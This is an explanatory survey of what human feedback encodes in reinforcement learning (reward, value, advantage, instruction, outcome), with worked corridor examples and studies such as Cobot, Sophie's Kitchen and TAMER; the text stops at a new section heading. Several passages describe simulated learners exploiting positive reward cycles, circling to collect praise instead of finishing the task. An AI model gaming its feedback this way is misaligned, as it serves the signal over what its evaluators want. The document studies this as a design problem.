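# What human feedback encodes: reward, value, advantage, instruction or outcome

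## The quantities that feedback could report

In machine learning, human feedback is any judgment a person makes about a learning system's behaviour in order to improve that behaviour. The person may press a button for "good" or "bad" as a robot moves, score a piece of work, or watch two short recordings and pick the better one. Designers use such judgments when people can recognise good behaviour more easily than they can write a formula for it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used about an hour of a person's comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no obvious scoring rule. Companies now train language models on the same kind of judgment.

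The learner receives the judgment only as a number or a choice, and the designer of the learning algorithm has to decide what it measures before the algorithm can use it. Suppose an evaluator (the person who gives the feedback) watches a robot take one step down a corridor and praises it. The praise could be a reward for that step, a forecast of where the step leads, a remark that the robot is doing better than before, a statement that this was the right move, or relief that nothing went wrong. Each meaning requires a different calculation, and a learner that uses the wrong one can behave in ways the evaluator never wanted.

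### Reward, value and advantage

Most of the candidate meanings come from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and error which actions bring good results. At each moment the learner is in some state, meaning the facts about its situation that affect what can happen next, such as a robot's position and speed. It takes an action and enters a new state. Its policy is the rule, possibly involving chance, for choosing an action in each state.

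After every action the learner receives a reward, one number that scores that single step. Its aim is a large return, the sum of the rewards over the whole course of its behaviour. Designers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ at 0 only the immediate reward counts. With γ at 1 a reward counts the same whenever it comes.

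A reward on its own can mislead, because a costly step may open the way to a large gain. Two further quantities look ahead. The state value V is the return to expect from a state under a given policy, and the action value Q is the return to expect from taking one particular action first and following the policy after that. If action a takes the learner from state s to state s′ and earns reward r, then

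Q(s, a) = expected value of r + γV(s′)

where "expected" means averaged over whatever chance there is in the move. Subtracting one quantity from the other gives the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V is the average of Q over the policy's own choices, so a learner's advantages in any state average to zero over those choices. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) uses this fact in proving that one algorithm that learns from feedback converges. A positive advantage therefore means that an action is better than the learner's average choice in that state, even if the learner's policy is bad.

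V, Q and A all change when the policy changes. An asterisk marks the versions that belong to an optimal policy, one that no other policy beats from any state. V* is the best return obtainable from a state. Q* is the return from an action if the learner behaves optimally ever after, and the optimal advantage is the gap between them:

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

The advantage is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other because, as Baird (1993) put it in *Advantage Updating*, the best action has no advantage over itself. Baird wanted this quantity for controllers that make many decisions a second. One wrong decision then barely changes the total reward, so action values are close together within a state but far apart between distant states. Subtracting V* removes the value shared by all actions in a state and leaves the differences that matter for choosing among them. A similar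 problem may arise with human evaluators. An evaluator who reported Q* would have to give a good move and a poor one nearly the same high mark whenever the learner was already close to success.

Everyday usage is looser than these formulas. The glossary of the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes reward as a number for the "desirability of an action or state", which would also describe a value. A number is a reward because the learner adds it to all the other rewards.

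### A corridor with three cells

A small example shows how much these quantities differ. Three cells, A, B and C, are in a row from left to right, with a goal to the right of C. The learner can step left or right. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal adds 10 and ends the task. If the learner steps left from A, it hits a wall and stays in A, but still receives the −1. Rewards are not discounted.

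The best policy is to walk right. From C that takes one step and returns −1 + 10 = 9, so V* at C is 9. Each extra step earns another −1, so V* is 8 at B and 7 at A. At B, a step right earns −1 and leads to C, so its Q* is −1 + 9 = 8. A step left also earns −1 but leads to A, so its Q* is −1 + 7 = 6. Subtracting V* at B gives optimal advantages of 0 for the step right and −2 for the step left. The step left loses two points because it wastes one step and the learner needs another to undo it.

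A learner that tosses a coin at every step does much worse. Its state values have to satisfy three equations at once:

V(A) = −1 + ½V(A) + ½V(B)

V(B) = −1 + ½V(A) + ½V(C)

V(C) = −1 + ½V(B) + ½ · 10

The solution is −2, 0 and 4. For this learner, a step right from B is worth −1 + 4 = 3. The learner expects 0 from B on average, so the step has an advantage of +3. A step left is worth −1 − 2 = −3, so its advantage is −3.

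| Cell and step | Reward | Q* | A* | Advantage over random movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | −1 | 7 | 0 | +1 |
| A, left | −1 | 6 | −1 | −1 |
| B, right | −1 | 8 | 0 | +3 |
| B, left | −1 | 6 | −2 | −3 |
| C, right | 9 | 9 | 0 | +5 |
| C, left | −1 | 7 | −2 | −5 |

So when the learner steps right from B, a truthful evaluator could respond with −1, 8, 0 or +3, or with the word "correct", which represents no number.

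Several of these quantities would make odd feedback. An evaluator who passed on the task's own rewards would penalise the correct and wrong steps from B equally. One who reported Q* would praise both, the wrong one slightly less. One who reported A* would stay silent after correct steps and scold wrong ones. The advantage over random movement is the only column in which correct steps are positive and wrong steps negative, as in ordinary praise and scolding. But if the learner comes to take the correct step every time, its V at B rises from 0 to 8, and the advantage of that step falls from +3 to 0.

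The sign of feedback alone isn't enough to establish which quantity it reports, though, because people may choose their own zero point. Someone who has action values in mind could treat a value of 7 as neutral and call 8 good and 6 bad.

### Choosing between two segments

Some evaluators give comparisons rather than numbers. Christiano and colleagues showed people two clips of a learner's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. People picked the better clip, declared a tie or said they could not compare the two, taking three to five seconds on average. Such a clip is usually called a segment, which is a short run of states and actions.

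A segment shows what the learner did and carries no scores, so the algorithm has to work the scores out from the choices. It starts with a scoring function g, usually a neural network, that assigns a number to every step. Adding the numbers within a segment σ gives a total S(σ). A preference model then converts the two totals into the probability that an evaluator will choose the first segment:

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[S(σ₁) − S(σ₂)]))

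This is the logistic function, which is called the Bradley-Terry model when applied to paired comparisons. If the totals are equal, each segment has a 50% chance of being preferred. A 2-point lead raises the leader's chance to 88%, and a 4-point lead raises it to 98%. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to chess Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins.

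Fitting g means adjusting it until the probabilities match what evaluators chose. For each comparison the algorithm stores two labels, μ₁ and μ₂, which are 1 and 0 if the evaluator chose the first segment, 0 and 1 if they chose the second, and ½ each for a tie. It then makes the following sum over all comparisons, the cross-entropy loss, as small as it can:

loss = − Σ [ μ₁ log P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) + μ₂ log P(σ₂ preferred to σ₁) ]

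If the model gave 88% to the segment that the evaluator went on to choose, that comparison adds 0.13 to the loss. If the evaluator chose the other segment, it adds 2.13. Confident mistakes therefore add the most to the loss, and fitting reduces it by raising the totals of chosen segments relative to rejected ones. The formula uses only the difference between totals, so adding 5 to the score of every step would not change any probability, as long as the two segments had the same length.

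Neither the formula nor the loss determines what g measures. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, leave g unspecified in the formula for this reason. In the corridor, evaluators might compare a segment of one step right from B with a segment of one step left from B. If they score by reward, both segments total −1 and each is equally likely to be chosen. If they score by Q* or by A*, the step right scores 2 points higher, and they choose it 88% of the time. If they score by advantage over a randomly moving learner, it scores 6 points higher, and they choose it more than 99% of the time.

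The candidate quantities can differ more over longer segments. A walk from A through B to C and a walk from C through B to A both collect −2 in reward, but their optimal advantages sum to 0 and −4, respectively. Researchers call the summed reward partial return and the negated sum of optimal advantages regret, and these are the two main candidates for g. According to *SP3O* (2026), a recent proposal for learning from segment preferences, most existing work assumes partial return. Researchers who make that assumption treat the fitted g as a reward and train a policy to accumulate it, regardless of how evaluators made their choices.

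### Five readings, and what would tell them apart

Five accounts of what evaluators report recur in this literature.

- As reward, feedback scores the single step just taken, and the learner should behave so as to collect the largest total.
- As value, feedback estimates the whole return to expect from the action, on the understanding that the learner afterwards behaves as the evaluator would like.
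- As advantage, feedback measures how much better or worse the action was than what this learner would ordinarily have done in that state.
- As instruction, feedback tells the learner whether the action was the one the evaluator wants in that state.
- As outcome, feedback is a verdict on how things actually turned out, luck included.

The optimal advantage has no separate line because it overlaps with two of the other quantities. It ranks the actions within a state exactly as Q* does, and it is zero for the correct action, so it identifies that action much as an instruction would.

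Published papers disagree about which reading of feedback a given algorithm embodies. TAMER is an early system that predicts how much approval each action would get and takes the action with the highest prediction. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) argues that an attentive evaluator has already weighed an action's long-term effects, so the feedback labels the action directly and the learner has no need to add up future feedback. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) lists TAMER under value, whereas *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes it as replacing the task's reward. The survey lists Advise, an algorithm that counts "right" and "wrong" labels for each action, under reward, while the 2026 paper classes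 it as a source of labels for the policy.

These readings are easy to confuse because a learner that takes the most approved action in its current state needs only a ranking. At B, 8 is higher than 6, 0 is higher than −2, and "correct" is better than "incorrect", so the learner chooses the same action under every reading. Since its behavior can't show which reading is right, the evidence has to come from the evaluators.

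The simplest test compares two actions that earn the same immediate reward but have different prospects, such as the two steps from B. If feedback on them differs, evaluators are not reporting the task's reward, and value becomes more plausible. The same comparison separates reward from outcome if the verdict covers where the learner ended up. When evaluators judge only the events they see, reward and outcome are almost indistinguishable. Christiano and colleagues encouraged this kind of judgment by asking evaluators for the clip in which "better things happen" and telling them to go only by what they saw.

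This test has a gap, because an evaluator can invent rewards and might give more for a step right than for a step left while still expecting the learner to add them up. Loops make it possible to tell this evaluator from one who is giving instructions. If the evaluator gives one point for each step right and nothing for a step left, a learner that maximises its total will shuttle between B and C for ever, gaining a point per round trip, while a learner that takes each point to mean "correct" will walk to the goal. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) build their experiments on such positive reward cycles. They reason that an evaluator who intends the learner to add up feedback should avoid creating these cycles, or remove them once the learner begins to circle, while an evaluator who is giving instructions has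 no such reason. The task must have several states for this to work, because reward and instruction predict the same feedback when the whole task is to press a particular lever once.

Feedback that reported Q* would create even worse loops, since a round trip from B to C and back would earn 8 + 7 = 15 points. Advantages create no such loops here. Over the same trip, a learner that moves randomly collects +3 − 5 = −2 points, which equals the penalty for the two steps because the state values cancel. So the total over a loop cannot distinguish reward from advantage as long as the learner's behavior stays the same.

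Advantage can be told apart from reward, value and instruction by holding the action fixed and varying how the learner behaved beforehand. The step right from B still has a reward of −1 and a Q* of 8, and it is still correct, but its advantage over the learner's current behaviour changes. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, ran this comparison with a virtual dog that took a safe but roundabout route. Evaluators tended to approve of the first step if the dog had previously walked straight through forbidden cells, and to disapprove if it had previously taken the same route or a better one. This change of sign is stronger evidence for the advantage reading than feedback that only fades as the learner improves, because fading would also fit an evaluator who is getting tired, as MacGlashan and colleagues point out.

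Distinguishing value from instruction requires comparing feedback across states. Steps right from A, B and C are all correct, but their action values rise from 7 to 9. A step left from C has a Q* of 7, the same as a step right from A. An evaluator reporting values would therefore rate a wrong step near the goal the same as a correct step far from it, whereas an evaluator giving instructions would reject the first and approve the second.

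The outcome reading requires an element of chance, which the corridor has lacked so far. A patch of ice at B would add it, so that a step right usually reaches C but occasionally slides the learner back to A. If slides are rare, stepping right is still the best choice, and its expected return, advantage and correctness are the same whether or not the learner slips this time. Scolding after a slip and praise after a clean step would therefore point to outcome rather than value, advantage or instruction. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the opposite case of a winning lottery ticket, where the purchase was a poor decision with an excellent result. They suspect that people can judge either the decision or the result, and that training or interface design can influence which one they judge.

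## Feedback as reward to be added up

The oldest way for a machine to learn from praise and scolding is ordinary reinforcement learning with a person controlling the reward. The person sends a number, and the algorithm treats it like any other reward from the environment. Robots and game characters had learned this way for years when Thomaz (2006), in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, asked whether people give rewards the way the algorithm assumes.

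Thomaz's experiments used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate of Q for every action in every state. When action a leads from state s to state s′ and brings reward r, the algorithm makes this change:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate among the actions available in the new state, and α controls how far one experience moves the estimate. Thomaz set α to 0.3 and γ to 0.75. With this update, praise for one step spreads back to the steps that led to it. If all estimates start at zero and a person gives +1 for a step, the estimate for that step rises to 0.3. The next time the learner takes the preceding step, the estimate for that earlier step rises by 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.3, or about 0.07, even if the person gives no feedback.

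This only teaches the right behaviour if the evaluator meets some conditions, probably without having heard of them:

- Feedback has to concern what the learner has just done, since that is the action the algorithm credits.
- The scale has to stay put, so that the same step in the same state earns the same number early and late in training.
- Silence has to mean zero. An evaluator who is satisfied can't simply stop praising.
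- No loop of behaviour may earn a profit.

### A loop that pays

In the corridor, moving back and forth between B and C earned a point per round when steps left scored 0. A small penalty for steps left doesn't fix this. Suppose the evaluator gives +1 for each step right and −0.5 for each step left. Walking straight from A to the goal earns 3 points, but each detour from C to B and back adds −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, so a learner that maximizes its total still never reaches the goal.

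The evaluator could remove this positive reward cycle (a loop that earns net positive feedback) by subtracting at least one point for each step left. In general, the feedback around every loop has to sum to zero or less, and an evaluator can't check that by looking at one action at a time.

Discounting can hide the problem. With γ at 0.75, a learner at C gets a discounted return of 1 point from finishing and about 0.57 from shuttling forever, so it finishes. Shuttling gives the higher return once γ is above roughly 0.82. Penalties built into the task also help. Adding the corridor's own −1 per step to the evaluator's feedback would turn the gain of 0.5 per round into a loss of 1.5.

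### Cobot and the users who went quiet

In 2000, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues tried this reading on a whole community in *Cobot*. Cobot was a program in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people type commands to chat and act out gestures. It spent most of its time in a public room that usually held between five and twenty users. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions: stay silent, raise a topic in one of four ways, introduce two users, comment on the mood of the room, or start one of two kinds of "roll call", a local word game in which people sign up to a phrase such as being tired of Monica Lewinsky.

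Users could type commands to reward or punish Cobot, and the algorithm also counted hugs and spanks, at a lower weight. It credited all feedback to Cobot's latest chosen action, then passed some of the credit back to earlier actions in the standard way. Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies for the users in the room.

In five months Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one for every twenty actions. Cobot learned well from users who gave enough feedback. User M gave feedback 594 times, and the policy for M chose roll calls 99% of the time, which matched M's rewards. User S gave feedback 69 times, and the policy for S chose social commentary 38% of the time, compared with 11% for a random choice. But of the 254 users, 218 gave feedback twenty times or fewer, and for most people the learned policy stayed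 close to random.

Cobot's average reward fell, though, which would usually mean it was getting worse. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000), a longer account of the experiment, also plots the amount of feedback, regardless of whether it was positive or negative. That amount also fell, so a turn from praise to punishment can't be the whole explanation. The paper offers two others. One is that users' tastes change, and a novelty they enjoy in May may annoy them by October. The other is that satisfied users stop bothering to give feedback. M and S both gave it less often even though Cobot had learned what they liked.

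Under either explanation, the feedback scale is not stable. The second seems to me a bigger problem for a reward learner, which counts silence as zero and so lowers its rating of behaviour the user has come to take for granted.

But the evidence for both is thin. Isbell and colleagues admit that drift is hard to quantify, and two users who go quiet might be content, bored or tired. Some rewards were also credited to the wrong action. Cobot still answered people who spoke to it, and when they rewarded an answer, the algorithm credited the last action Cobot had chosen on its own.

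### Sophie's Kitchen

The Cobot logs recorded when users sent rewards but not what they meant by them. To find out, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, built a computer game in which a simulated robot called Sophie has to learn to bake a cake. The robot must put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen has around 10,000 possible states.

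Eighteen players trained Sophie by dragging the mouse up for a positive message or down for a negative one, on a scale from −1 to +1. They could not tell it what to do. They earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the task Sophie could do alone after training. Players could also click on an object to make a message about it. The instructions described these messages as feedback too, and the learning algorithm ignored which object the player had chosen. The researchers included the clicks to learn what players had in mind.

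Many players had the next action in mind. Eight of the 18 aimed fewer than half of their object messages at the thing Sophie had last used. The clearest sign was that 15 players rewarded an empty bowl or tray still on the shelf at least once. Sophie had done nothing useful with it yet, so the researchers took the reward to mean "pick this up". The algorithm instead applied the reward to whatever Sophie had just done, such as turning towards the shelf.

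This test covers only messages attached to an object, and clicking on an object is a natural way to ask for it. Some players said afterwards that they never understood what the object messages did. So the study is good evidence that people want to steer the learner and will use a reward channel to do it, but weaker evidence about ordinary praise with no object attached.

Players' messages were also mostly positive (69.8% on average), and most players leaned that way even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that players wanted to encourage the robot, or that they gave up on negative messages because Sophie didn't visibly react to them. The encouragement explanation has some support, since MacQuarrie (2012), summarising a later article by Thomaz and Breazeal, reports that positive and negative feedback evened out once players could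 direct a reward at the robot itself.

Mostly positive feedback is risky for a learner that adds up rewards, because it takes negative feedback to cancel the gain from repeating a loop of actions. Sophie's Kitchen had a built-in penalty of 0.04 per step, so a two-step loop lost only 0.08, while a single message could be worth a full point. But the 69.8% figure counts messages and ignores their size, so it doesn't establish that any loop produced a net gain.

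Thomaz also tested the idea that players who send a negative message want something to happen next. In one version of the game, Sophie responded to a clearly negative message by undoing its last action where it could, such as by putting down what it had just picked up. Among 97 people who played online, this cut the average number of failed attempts from 6.9 to 4.4. The number of actions needed to learn the task fell by 12%, a difference that could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.09). But undoing a mistake may help whatever the player meant by the message, so the result is stronger evidence that undoing is good design than that players were asking for it.

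### A separate channel for guidance

If people use rewards to point at the next action, an obvious remedy is to give them another way to point, and Thomaz added one. The player could right-click an object during a short pause before each action, and Sophie then chose at random among the actions involving that object. Rewards worked as before.

An expert first trained 20 agents, with and without guidance, following the best procedure available in each case. Thomaz then compared ordinary players who had the guidance channel with a group who had only feedback. The averages were:

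| Measure | Expert, feedback only | Expert, with guidance | Players, feedback only | Players, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training trials | 6.4 | 4.5 | 28.5 | 14.6 |
| Actions | 151.5 | 92.6 | 816.4 | 368 |
| Failed trials | 4.4 | 2.3 | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Different states visited | 43.5 | 25.9 | 124.4 | 62.7 |

Ordinary players needed 55% fewer actions with guidance. The expert, who knew how to use the reward channel, still needed 39% fewer, presumably because pointing at the right object spares the learner a lot of blind searching. This counts against attributing the players' entire reduction to misread rewards. Their larger reduction may come partly from keeping guidance out of the reward, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

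Later designers kept separate channels. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* extends TAMER, which had one button for positive feedback and one for negative, by adding a second pair for judging behaviour that signals what the learner intends to do.

### The case for adding feedback up

The main advantages of treating feedback as reward are practical. The learner can use standard algorithms unchanged, add the person's feedback to the task's own rewards, and keep exploring when nobody is teaching it. Both experiments partly support this. Cobot learned what M liked, and 17 of the 18 players taught Sophie, an unmodified Q-learner, to bake.

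Neither success depended much on adding up rewards, though. For M, Cobot only had to learn which of nine actions to prefer, and a ranking would have been enough. Sophie's discount factor reduces a reward ten steps away to under 6% of its value, and one recipe that Thomaz spells out takes 28 actions, so the feedback players gave along the way must have provided most of the guidance.

A second defence is that people might eventually learn to supply proper incentives. Sophie's players did adapt. They sent an average of 0.77 messages per action, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of training as they came to believe that their feedback was working. Many stopped sending object messages after noticing that they made no difference. Many also described Sophie as learning in stages, with large, sudden improvements, which is a fair description of how a Q-learner looks from outside.

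But Sophie's players learned how much feedback to give, and changing the rate of feedback also changes the scale of the reward. They gave more feedback as time went on, although the algorithm benefits more from early rewards than from late ones. Cobot's users gave less over time, perhaps because they had months and no end point, while Sophie's players had one session and a score to earn. Neither group had to discover that praise can lead a learner to repeat a loop of actions to collect more reward. Ho, Cushman and colleagues later tested whether people correct such a loop once they see the learner repeating it.

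## Feedback as an estimate of an action's value

TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement") does not add up feedback over time, because Knox and Stone assumed that each score already takes account of where the action leads. The learner therefore gains nothing by repeating a loop of actions to collect more feedback. When a game gives a reward only at the end, a learner has to work out which of its many earlier moves led to the reward. Feedback from a person watching the game makes this much easier, because it can come within moments of a move.

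Zhang and colleagues formalize this reading. The evaluator has a desired policy, π_H, in mind, and the score for an action is roughly its Q-value under π_H. This definition doesn't include the learner's policy, so the feedback is policy-independent. The same action in the same state should earn the same score whether the learner is a beginner or an expert.

### From a button press to an action

TAMER repeats three operations: it assigns credit, updates a prediction and picks an action.

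Credit has to be assigned first, because people take time to react and a fast learner may have made several more moves before the score arrives. TAMER assumes a probability distribution for the delay and gives each recent step a share of the credit equal to the probability that the evaluator was responding to it. Knox and Stone tested this on tasks including Mountain Car, in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough momentum to reach the top. The car acted about every 150 milliseconds, and they assumed the delay was equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. If a button press arrives just as a step finishes, that step gets no credit because it is too recent for the evaluator to be responding to it. The step before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

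The second operation is supervised regression, which means adjusting a formula until its predictions match known answers. TAMER describes each step by a list of numbers f, such as the car's position and speed, and predicts the score by multiplying these by a list of weights w. If F is the average of the recent lists, weighted by their shares of the credit, and the evaluator gives score h, the update is

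w ← w + α(h − w·F)F

where α sets the size of the correction. A prediction that was too low rises, and so do the predictions for similar steps.

Finally, the learner takes the action with the highest predicted score, Ĥ:

a = argmax Ĥ(s, a)

The learner doesn't experiment on purpose. If it takes a bad action, the evaluator gives it negative feedback until its prediction for that action drops below its prediction for another, which it then tries. This fails if the evaluator doesn't know about the best action.

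Choosing this way is the same as reinforcement learning with the discount factor γ set to 0, and researchers call such a learner myopic. The second term in the formula Q(s, a) = r + γV(s′) is then zero, so the value of an action is just its predicted score. A task with only one step has the same effect, as when a designer treats a language model's whole reply as a single action.

Myopia removes the incentive to loop. In the corridor, where the evaluator gives +1 for each step right and −0.5 for each step left, TAMER at C compares 1 with −0.5, steps right and finishes. It ignores the extra half-point it could earn by first stepping left and coming back. A TAMER learner can still go in circles, but only if a wrong action has the highest predicted score somewhere on the loop, and the evaluator can break the loop by correcting that action.

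In Knox and Stone's first trials, nine people taught TAMER to play Tetris, and by the third game it was clearing about 66 lines per game. The best comparable program, which also updated as it played, had peaked at 50 lines after 120 games. Programs that searched for good policies over thousands of games eventually did far better, and one cleared more than 580,000 lines. So human judgement was a fast way to reach a decent level. Nobody had tried adding up the same judgements, so it was unknown whether that would have worked worse.

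### Turning up the discount factor

To find out, Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, reused the feedback that 19 people had given in Mountain Car. They froze the model of each person's scores and used its predictions as the reward for a standard reinforcement learner, with γ set to various values from 0 to 1.

The car failed to reach the top within the 400-step limit, the worst possible result, under all 19 models with γ at 1 and under 18 of them with γ at 0.99. Yet under every model, the learner collected more predicted praise at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched the learner under five of the models, and each time the car kept circling through much the same states.

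But these 19 people had been training a myopic learner and may have adapted their scoring to it. In a second experiment, 42 people recruited online therefore trained a learner that was already using the discount factor under test. They taught a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 steps. They pressed one key to give +1 and another to give −1. The robot predicted scores as TAMER does, then planned ahead by recalculating the value of every cell about 40 times per step. Its planning was close to perfect for the scores it had learned, so a failure would suggest a problem with the objective rather than the planner.

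Training stopped after five arrivals at the water or 300 steps. The group sizes and significance tests imply these numbers of people whose robot arrived all five times:

| Discount factor | Full success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 of 10 |
| 0.7 | 7 of 8 |
| 0.9 | 5 of 10 |
| 1 | 1 of 7 |

The groups are small, and the gap between 0 and 0.7 could easily be due to chance, but the gap between 0 and 1 is very unlikely to be (p = 0.0006).

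The feedback from 35 of the 42 people contained at least one positive reward cycle. But people did adapt to the learner they were given. At γ = 0 everyone gave more reward than punishment, while at 0.99 and above most gave more punishment. One person in the 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. This adaptation somewhat supports the hope that evaluators can learn to supply proper incentives, but the feedback from half of those who gave mostly punishment still contained a positive reward cycle.

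### Why it matters that the task ends

Thomaz's players had leaned towards praise, and so did the people who trained TAMER. Of 46 trainers in Tetris or Mountain Car, 45 gave more reward than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave mostly reward even though their learners couldn't clear ten lines in a game.

A learner that adds up feedback then loses further praise by reaching the goal. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a loop that yields an average of 0.5 per step is worth about 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50 points. The evaluator would have to make finishing worth more than that.

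Suppose a generous evaluator adds a bonus b to every score. If the task ends after T steps, the bonuses add

b(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ⁻¹)

to the return. This grows with T, so the learner gains by taking longer. If the task never ends, the bonuses add b / (1 − γ) whatever the learner does, and its ranking of policies stays the same.

Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, therefore made the maze task continuing. When the robot reached the water, it went back to the start, and it planned as if this were any other move. The corridor shows why this helps. With the same scores of +1 and −0.5 and γ at 0.99, a learner at C gets 1 point for finishing and about 25 for moving back and forth between C and B forever. If the goal leads back to A instead, walking right forever is worth 100.

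A new group of 107 people trained robots in the continuing maze. At γ = 0.99, 19 of 23 succeeded fully, as did 14 of 20 at γ = 0.9. Success was similar at 0 and 0.7, but fell to 12 of 23 at γ = 1. Designers normally avoid γ = 1 for endless tasks because the sum of rewards can become infinite.

This weakens the case against adding up feedback. The failures in the first maze came from the combination of mostly positive feedback, a far-sighted learner and a task that ended. The success of myopic learning also doesn't prove that people have values in mind, since someone who pressed one key for every correct move and the other for every wrong move would teach TAMER just as well. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), Knox and Stone call this strategy plausible and note that participants' descriptions of their own training support it. None of these experiments checked whether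 scores rise as the learner nears the goal, as they would if feedback encoded values.

An evaluator could also avoid loops by giving only negative scores, which push the learner to finish quickly, but this works only if every ending is good. Knox and Stone added a pit to the maze, closer to the start than the water. When falling into the pit ends the task, a robot that receives only punishment does best by jumping in. With the pit in place and γ at 0.99, the robot again did much better in the continuing version.

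Knox and Stone also tried a weaker planner, which concentrated on cells near the robot. It beat the thorough planner in the version that ended, and they suspect this was because it was worse at finding loops that gave net positive reward.

### When scores drift or stop

If feedback is policy-independent, a correct step should receive the same score the hundredth time as the first. From the start, however, Knox and Stone expected evaluators to raise their standards as the learner improved. They called the evaluator's scoring a "moving target", though they had not tested the idea. TAMER adjusts for such changes by updating continually, so that recent scores count for more than old ones.

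This is enough as long as the right action keeps the highest predicted score, but it may not. Suppose an evaluator starts out lenient, giving 1 for the right move and 0.4 for a clumsy one, and later gives only 0.2 for the right move. The prediction for the right move falls towards 0.2, while the prediction for the clumsy move stays at 0.4 because the learner has stopped making it and gets no new scores for it. Once the prediction for the right move drops below 0.4, the learner goes back to the clumsy move. The stricter evaluator will presumably punish that move and correct the learner, but only after it has relapsed. Feedback that changed sign with the learner's current policy would be a more serious problem, because no fixed score could describe the action.

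Silence is a separate problem because, if feedback estimates an action's value, a score of zero is a forecast but silence may not be one. The original TAMER makes no update when the score is zero, because the evaluator may be distracted or may have left satisfied. This suits people like Cobot's users, who went quiet. Most of the Tetris trainers had also stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, and their learners kept the policy they had.

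The robots in the maze used the opposite rule. They updated their predictions at every step and counted silence as zero, so the predicted score of a move that had earned praise fell whenever the evaluator said nothing.

Whether a learner should skip silence or count it as zero depends on the person giving feedback. Zhang and colleagues report that Loftin and colleagues found that some people reward correct actions and ignore wrong ones, while others mainly punish. Silence from the first kind of evaluator suggests that the action was wrong, while silence from the second suggests that it was correct. Skipping silence discards this information, and counting it as zero helps only if the learner's other predictions happen to be on the right side of zero. Zhang and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Cederborg and colleagues told evaluators in advance that the learner would take silence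 as positive or as negative. The learner performed well only when it interpreted silence the way the evaluators had been told it would.

### What a myopic learner gives up

A learner that treats each score as a judgment of a single action can learn what to do in each state but not the goal of the task. Knox and Stone tested the effect of this limitation after training in the continuing maze, using only the robots that had succeeded fully. They blocked the shortest route two cells before the water and gave each robot 100 steps to get there. Nine of the 19 robots trained at γ = 0.99 found another way, compared with one of 14 at 0.9, one of 12 at 1, and none at 0 or 0.7.

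They also started the robots from ten cells that were off the shortest route. Of the 19 robots trained at γ = 0.99, 18 reached the water from all ten. Robots trained at different discount factors may have had different amounts of practice in those cells, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Still, a myopic robot that has learned only which moves its evaluator liked has little to guide it when those moves are unavailable, so the evaluator has to teach the detour as well.

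Myopia also makes the learner dependent on the evaluator's foresight. If a move does some harm now but brings a larger benefit twenty steps later, and the evaluator doesn't foresee the benefit and gives negative feedback, TAMER learns to avoid the move and can't detect the mistake from its own calculations.

One reply is that people can often judge better than they can perform, so the limit is what the evaluator can recognise. Zhang and colleagues report that Warnell and colleagues extended TAMER to learn from the images of an Atari bowling game and produced learners that outplayed their own trainers. Another reply, for tasks with their own reward, is Knox and Stone's proposal to rely on the person early in training and on the task's reward later, when fine-tuning matters more.

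The most ambitious reply is to make the task continuing and let the learner plan far ahead, as the robots at γ = 0.99 did. But the maze had only 30 cells. In larger tasks a learner can't recalculate every value and has to concentrate on states near its current one, so the positive bias becomes a problem again. When Knox and Stone used their weaker planner in the continuing maze without the pit, the median time to the first arrival rose from 70 steps to 250. They attributed this to the robot staying where it had already been, because praise raised the value of familiar cells while cells it hadn't considered kept a value of 0. They recommended myopic learning for practical use and left far-sighted learning from human feedback as a research problem.

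## Feedback as advantage over the learner's current behaviour

TAMER can follow an evaluator whose standards gradually rise, but it cannot represent one who praises a clumsy learner for a move and scolds a skilled one for the same move. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that people do give feedback this way. On their account, an evaluator forms an expectation of how the learner behaves and judges each action against it, so the feedback approximates the advantage under the learner's current policy. They call such feedback policy-dependent.

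### The dog that took the long way round

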